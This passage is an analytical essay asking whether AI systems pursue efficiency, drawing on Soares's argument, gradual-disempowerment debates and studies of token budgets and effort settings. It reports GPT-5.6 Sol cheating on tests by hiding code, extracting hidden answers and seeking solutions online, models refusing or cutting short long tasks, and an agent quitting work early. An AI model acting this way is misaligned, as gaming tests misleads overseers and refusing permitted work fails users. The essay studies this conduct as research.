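If a tree falls across the 6 km road, the shaped robot stops at it, while the instrumental robot takes the other road. A depot that needs parcels delivered through a year of storms will need robots that can find another way, so Soares seems right that a fixed left turn won't be enough for hard jobs. But his definition doesn't remove the difference between the robots, because they behave differently when the road is blocked.

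A persistent system also always persists towards a particular goal. A robot that reaches the village through every storm wants deliveries in Soares's sense, even if it takes the longest road each time. To find out whether it wants efficiency, we would have to put obstacles in the way of saving energy and see whether it found new ways to save. If it did so only when charge was scarce, the efficiency would be instrumental. So even if all capable systems want things, they need not want efficiency for its own sake.

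Some evidence links persistence with long jobs. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports small tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software. Soares would expect this correlation, but we'd also expect it if better models simply do better at most tests. Adapting to a change in a task also falls short of wanting an outcome.

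Several people replied to Soares that his sense of "want" is too weak to support the conclusions he and others draw from it. A chess program keeps steering towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but one commenter under his post pointed out that it does nothing if someone tips over the board. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, noted that a language model asked how to achieve some aim will suggest ways round each obstacle. It will then help with a different aim if someone asks. If this counts as wanting, the user can change what the model wants by changing the request, whereas arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't easily change or test.

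A defence of Soares is that nobody can write out a full plan for a long project beforehand, because experiments have too many possible results, each calling for a different next step. The plan has to include something that looks at the results as they arrive and decides what to do. But a person could ask an AI system for the best next action each time something happened. Another commenter imagined training a system for six-month projects by having people rate its work an hour at a time. The system might learn to aim for an hour's work that the rater would approve of, and have no aim that lasts six months. It is unclear whether it would do the whole project as well as a system that had such an aim.

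A third commenter suggested looking at where we draw the boundary of the system. A language model may have no lasting goal, but a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards a goal, and carries out each step, forms a larger system with the model that does pursue the goal. This resolves a good part of the dispute. For example, if a program queries a model every minute for the cheapest way to run a warehouse, the two together pursue low costs, while the model only answers the queries. Removing the program would end the pursuit without changing the model.

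Predictions might have settled the remaining disagreement. One commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems would write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with novels from an American bookshop, and expected them to do it without general goals. But the disagreement was about whether a system was still "tool-like", and others objected that no one knew how to measure that.

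Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a sceptical review on a computer science blog, the book's third chapter grants that AI doesn't have wants but maintains that we can reason about advanced AI as though it did. The reviewer doubts that we should. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) suggests that the idea comes so naturally because every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution.

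Reasoning "as though" can go wrong when conditions change, as Friedman's assumption about leaves and sunlight can. Soares himself warned in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI which mostly does what people want during training might not do what they want at all if it became more capable. This warning makes sense only if systems that behave alike in training can have different aims, so someone who accepts it can't also hold that the difference between being efficient and pursuing efficiency stops mattering in capable systems.

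### Harm without a motive

A system that doesn't care about efficiency can still do damage by being efficient. Suppose five companies deliver parcels with shaped robots. Each employs a dispatcher to check routes and listen to complaints, which adds 20p to the price of a parcel. One company dismisses its dispatcher and lowers its price. The other four lose customers and do the same. None has gained on its rivals, and no one checks the routes any more. Investors then start comparing the companies by parcels per kWh, and farms that take 6 kWh to reach lose their deliveries. None of the robots values that ratio, and the managers may all regret the farms' loss.

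*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes this kind of process across a whole society. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. As Jedlička summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI replaces human labour and then human decisions in the economy, AI-generated material changes the culture, and the state becomes effective but no longer answers to citizens. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people to work. Once that need ends, competition favours institutions that treat human involvement as a source of delay.

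Drexler had already described such tendencies in 2019, calling them "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light. Competition makes the world economy acquire resources and improve its technology, but no single agent plans this, and the economy should no more be credited with a will than an ecosystem should. Drexler was less worried about where this would lead, and argued that competitive pressures give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

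In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson says he thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment is overstated. He points out that people who stop earning wages can still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to their owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. The owners would also be the customers for whatever culture AI produced. Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence in this way. But he doubts that the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose theirs, since they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to prevent it. He finds the argument convincing only in versions where a small group ends up with power or where AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users don't share. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less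 likely than either of those outcomes.

Legal ownership may protect people less than Davidson suggests. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how it is spent. However, kings lost that power partly through war and revolution, so they did not simply drift into losing it without noticing. Davidson also sketches a version in which no human or machine seeks power, and he finds it more persuasive than he expected. In it, many companies sell AI that is slightly untruthful and flatters its users, people who refuse to use it fall behind, and the rest adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing.

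Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as protest, political movements and open conflict. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough people expected to lose control to AI, their reaction could change the outcome long before it arrived. In the parcel example, the farmers might form a cooperative or vote for a law about rural deliveries.

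This makes a smooth loss of power less likely, though Jedlička expects the alternatives to include serious social conflict. Neither critic shows that competition for efficiency is harmless. Davidson agrees that it could leave most people with little power, and the farmers have to notice the loss before they can organise against it.

The remedy depends on where the pressure comes from. If the companies dropped their dispatchers because of the price war, a law requiring every company to employ one would remove the advantage of dismissing them, and the robots would not need to change. The law would help less with an instrumental robot whose goal left out everything the dispatcher was there to protect. The company would employ her again, but the robot would still have a reason to avoid her.

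## Do present AI models act as if they cared about cost?

We knew how the four delivery robots were designed, so we could work out how each would behave when conditions changed. With a language model, we have to infer what produces its behaviour from the behaviour itself. Experimenters can count the resources a model uses, mainly tokens, steps, and calls to tools such as a search engine.

A model that doesn't care about cost could still act as if it did, for any of three reasons. Training may have left it with a habit, such as giving short answers, which would be shaped efficiency. It may be imitating people, who often write about boring tasks and running out of time. Or the prompt may contain an instruction to economise, which the model follows as it would an instruction to write in French.

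### A price on length

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the working can run to many thousands of tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, took a small model that could already reason about maths and put length into its reward. Each question came with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for the first version, L1-Exact, was

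reward = C − α × |target − length|

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set α at 0.0003, so missing the target by 100 tokens in either direction loses 0.03 points. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

reward = C × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a target of 1,000 tokens and the same α, correct answers of different lengths score as follows:

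| Length of a correct answer | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 600 tokens | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,400 tokens | 0.88 | 0.38 |

A wrong answer never scores above 0. L1-Exact penalises answers equally for being too short or too long, so it rewards padding when the target is longer than the answer needs to be. L1-Max rewards every token saved, even if accuracy falls somewhat. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time with 1,000 tokens averages 0.4 points, the same as one that is right about 65% of the time with 600.

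The length targets barely reduced accuracy. L1-Exact scored within about 1% of a version of the same model trained without length targets but under a similar limit on total length. L1-Max matched that version, sometimes using half as many tokens as L1-Exact. On maths problems, the average answer length was within about 3% of the target.

The models were trained only on mathematical problems. On tests of logical reasoning, graduate-level science and general knowledge, they still adjusted the length of their answers to the request, but the error rose to between 20% and 40%. The larger errors came mostly from requests for long answers to general-knowledge questions, which require little working out. Every test prompt specified a length, so the results don't show whether such a model would also be brief when nobody mentions length.

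L1-Exact can write 500 tokens for one request and 3,600 for another, which a system with only a fixed habit, like the robot that always turns left, couldn't do. Something in the network must therefore track length, at least roughly. But L1-Exact doesn't behave as if it valued brevity for its own sake, because it will write 3,600 tokens on request when fewer would do. We don't need instrumental pursuit to explain the result either, since the model had no other use for the tokens it saved.

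Other developers have adopted the method. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both penalties, using limits of up to 16,384 tokens.

 

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several 2026 models with related training. For example, Kimi K3 loses reward when it exceeds a token budget set for each problem, and Inkling's training includes a penalty for each token.

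### Expensive answers to easy questions

Even so, models can use a lot of computation on questions that need little thought. Many now have an effort setting, which users can raise for harder problems. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different settings on maths, science, command-line and software-repair tasks. To identify wasted computation, they looked at the tasks that a model solved at every setting, and found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

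GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cost an average of $0.27 per such software task at low effort and $1.24 at its second-highest setting, "xhigh". The average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Some of the extra work was checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, it averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips also kept checking a finished job, because it had no better use for its resources.

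The models may use more tokens at a high effort setting just because that is what the setting calls for, so the results don't show that they are indifferent to token use. The results are evidence against a strong desire to save tokens as an end in itself, since that should have reduced token use on easy tasks at every setting.

Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call processes the growing history of the task again, so the total cost was 4.58 times as high with reasoning off.

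Sun and colleagues also let models choose their own effort level after reading the task, but the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start at the lowest level and retry at the highest only if an outside check found the answer wrong. On the command-line tasks, this rule raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest level. An agent that saves effort instrumentally has to predict when more thinking will help. These models predicted it poorly, but they may still have been trying to save effort.

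Models do adjust their token use to the problem in other ways. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with people on six kinds of reasoning task. The models used more tokens on the kinds that took people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89 at every effort setting, and the fewest on arithmetic. This allocation looks sensible, but it could arise even if nothing in the model weighed effort against benefit, because harder problems may simply have more steps to write down.

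An agent that weighed effort against benefit should also think harder when more is at stake, other things being equal. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) asked models to decide how to divide work between people and AI. In an exploratory analysis, all ten reasoning models used more tokens when accuracy conflicted with people's enjoyment of the work, but nine of the ten used relatively fewer when the stakes were high. That seems to be the opposite of what such an agent would do, although high stakes may have made the right choice more obvious.

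### Budgets that agents leave unspent

A budget allows a more direct test, because an agent could put what it saves to use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. They limited how many times an agent could use each tool, then compared ordinary agents with agents that received a running count of the uses they had made and had left.

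These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
| With running count | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |

Given a limit of 100 searches, the ordinary agent left most of them unused. Liu and colleagues found that it stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck, without taking account of how many searches remained. Its low search count is therefore not evidence that it was trying to save searches.

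The agent with the running count reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, for 31% less money. But when both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the count spent more, opened nearly twice as many pages and answered more questions correctly. This is more consistent with an agent that uses its budget to get answers than with one that values saving for its own sake.

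The tracker began with advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and each update included an instruction to make the best use of the agent's resources. The improvement could have come from the count, the advice or both, so it isn't clear evidence that the agents pursued efficiency instrumentally. The experiment does show that the models could use information about a budget when they were given it.

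### Claude and the end of the window

Cognition had to redesign its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's context window is all the text it can take into account at once, including what it has written so far. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished as though it were near the end of its window, even when it had plenty of room left. Users hadn't asked for this behaviour, which Cognition called "context anxiety".

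Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the model from cutting its work short, so the team added more at the end. They then switched to a version of the model with a context window of one million tokens, but capped its use at 200,000. The model stopped cutting its work short, even though it had no more usable space than before.

Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation suggests why this worked. Sonnet 4.5 automatically receives the size of its window at the start of each request and an updated count of remaining tokens after each tool call. With the larger window, the count was presumably much higher. Anthropic had said that this tracking would help prevent the model from abandoning tasks too early, which is nearly the opposite of what Cognition saw.

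So the behaviour depended on how much space the model appeared to have, which a fixed habit that ignored the window can't explain. It could still be a trained response to a low token count, much like the cost-signal robot turning away from strain. It could also be instrumental, since an agent that expects to run out of space has a good reason to finish early. The need for repeated reminders counts somewhat against the instrumental explanation, because such an agent should stop rushing once it learns that there is enough space, but the model may not have given the reminders much weight. Cognition also noticed that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures for these wrong estimates.

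The model's behaviour fits poorly with the idea that it values using few tokens for its own sake, because it wrote itself more summaries when it had less space and sometimes used more tokens on them than on solving the problem.

Anthropic has confirmed the basic observation. One of its engineers found that summarising earlier parts of the conversation didn't solve the problem with Sonnet 4.5, and had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a handover note instead. The behaviour largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive automatic token counts, which is some evidence that the counts caused the behaviour, but differences in the models' training could also explain it.

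Several later Claude models can receive a countdown of their remaining tokens if a developer asks for one. Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that a model with far too small a budget, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early. It may also go over budget when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. This resembles instrumental reasoning about a scarce resource, but it is weak evidence of a general concern about cost, because the behaviour appears when a developer switches on a countdown meant to make models pace themselves.

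### A network that walks in circles

A much smaller system, trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban, learned to use a resource it could have saved. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that carries information forward from one move to the next, so each move gives it another round of computation.

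At the start of a Sokoban level, the network often "paces" in circles. These moves achieve nothing on the board, but they give the network time to improve its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that training rewards this behaviour, even though the usual Sokoban reward deducts a little for every move. Suppose, for illustration, that each move loses 0.1 points and solving the level earns 10. Four moves in a circle lose 0.4 points, so they raise the expected score if they increase the chance of solving the level by more than four percentage points.

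The network's pacing at the start rules out both a simple aversion to extra moves and a preference for few moves above everything else. It doesn't show whether the network weighs the downside of an extra move against the benefit of more computation. Training could have produced a habit of pacing because the benefit outweighed the downside, without the network comparing the two.

The network contains a representation of its plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does, so it has more than a habit. This is much better evidence of planning than a record of its moves would be. But a plan for pushing boxes doesn't have to include a penalty for each step, just as the instrumental robot's map wouldn't help it save charge without a model of the battery.

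### Shortcuts that take extra work

When a model cheats on a test, people often call it lazy. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

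The cheating made Sol's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.

A model that gets a high score by taking a shortcut may want to save effort, or it may want to pass the test by any available means. Under these two explanations, we'd expect different behaviour when the model can use more effort. If Sol cheated to save work, we'd expect it to cheat most at low effort.

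Sun and colleagues found the reverse. In the original version of their software-repair test, the project's history could contain the correct fix, and Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and blocked most internet access, Sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but these attempts failed. Its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% in the original version to 59.1% in the restricted one.

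Searching for solutions made the runs longer, so the shortcuts were not a way of saving effort. This holds even if a model at high effort does more of everything, including looking for answers. The results fit pursuit of a passing score better than avoidance of work, but they also fit a trained habit of trying every available source. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats, so the rates may not reflect a stable preference.

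### Models that call a task tedious

Models also express reluctance in words. For *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. The models gave repetitive tasks low ratings. One model wrote that it wasn't motivated to count from 1 to 1 billion because of the task's "repetitive and time-intensive nature." The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers asked again.

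When a model had to pick one of two tasks, it also tended to pick the one it had rated higher in a separate session. In pairs where it made the same choice twice, the chosen task had scored about 12 points higher on average. This match between ratings and choices is stronger evidence than the ratings alone, since the models couldn't see their earlier ratings when they chose.

But the choice was not a clean test of effort avoidance. In the card experiments with people, the two decks differed mainly in how often the task changed. The tasks in Nahum and colleagues' pairs could differ in subject, interest, difficulty and whether a model could do them at all. The researchers also stopped each model after it chose, so it never did the work. The ratings also don't look like signs of a general dislike of effort. The models tended to give higher motivation scores to tasks they rated as more challenging,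 and higher motivation went with slightly longer answers.

Imitation explains much of this pattern. The ratings correlated at 0.47 with how people expected a typical person to feel about the same tasks. The models even reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. People in the study expected humans to be keen on this and AI systems not to be. A model that had learned how people talk about volunteering would give this answer whether or not it had any preference about its own work.

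When the researchers added to the prompt that a task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard", models avoided the task and gave shorter, worse answers. Such a message might make people less willing to work, but a model could produce the same result by treating the message as an instruction or by continuing the text as a discouraged person would. Offers of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task but had mixed effects on how well they did it.

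Training can also produce apparent laziness directly. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models left out required parts of long answers. In one test, GPT-4o stopped at about a third of the required length. The suggested cause is that raters marked down long-winded answers during training, which left a habit of brevity. That is plausible for some models, but *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) points out that human raters have often preferred longer answers, which can produce the opposite habit.

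The refusals in *LIFEBench* (2025) look more deliberate. Some models declined requests for very long texts and gave the excessive length as a reason, while others offered an outline or a summary. *LIFEBench* attributes these failures to a "lazy" strategy instead of an inability to write more. But the reason a model gives may not be why it refused. It might refuse because it tracks how much text it would have to write, because training rewarded such refusals, or because people who receive such requests often say that they are too long.
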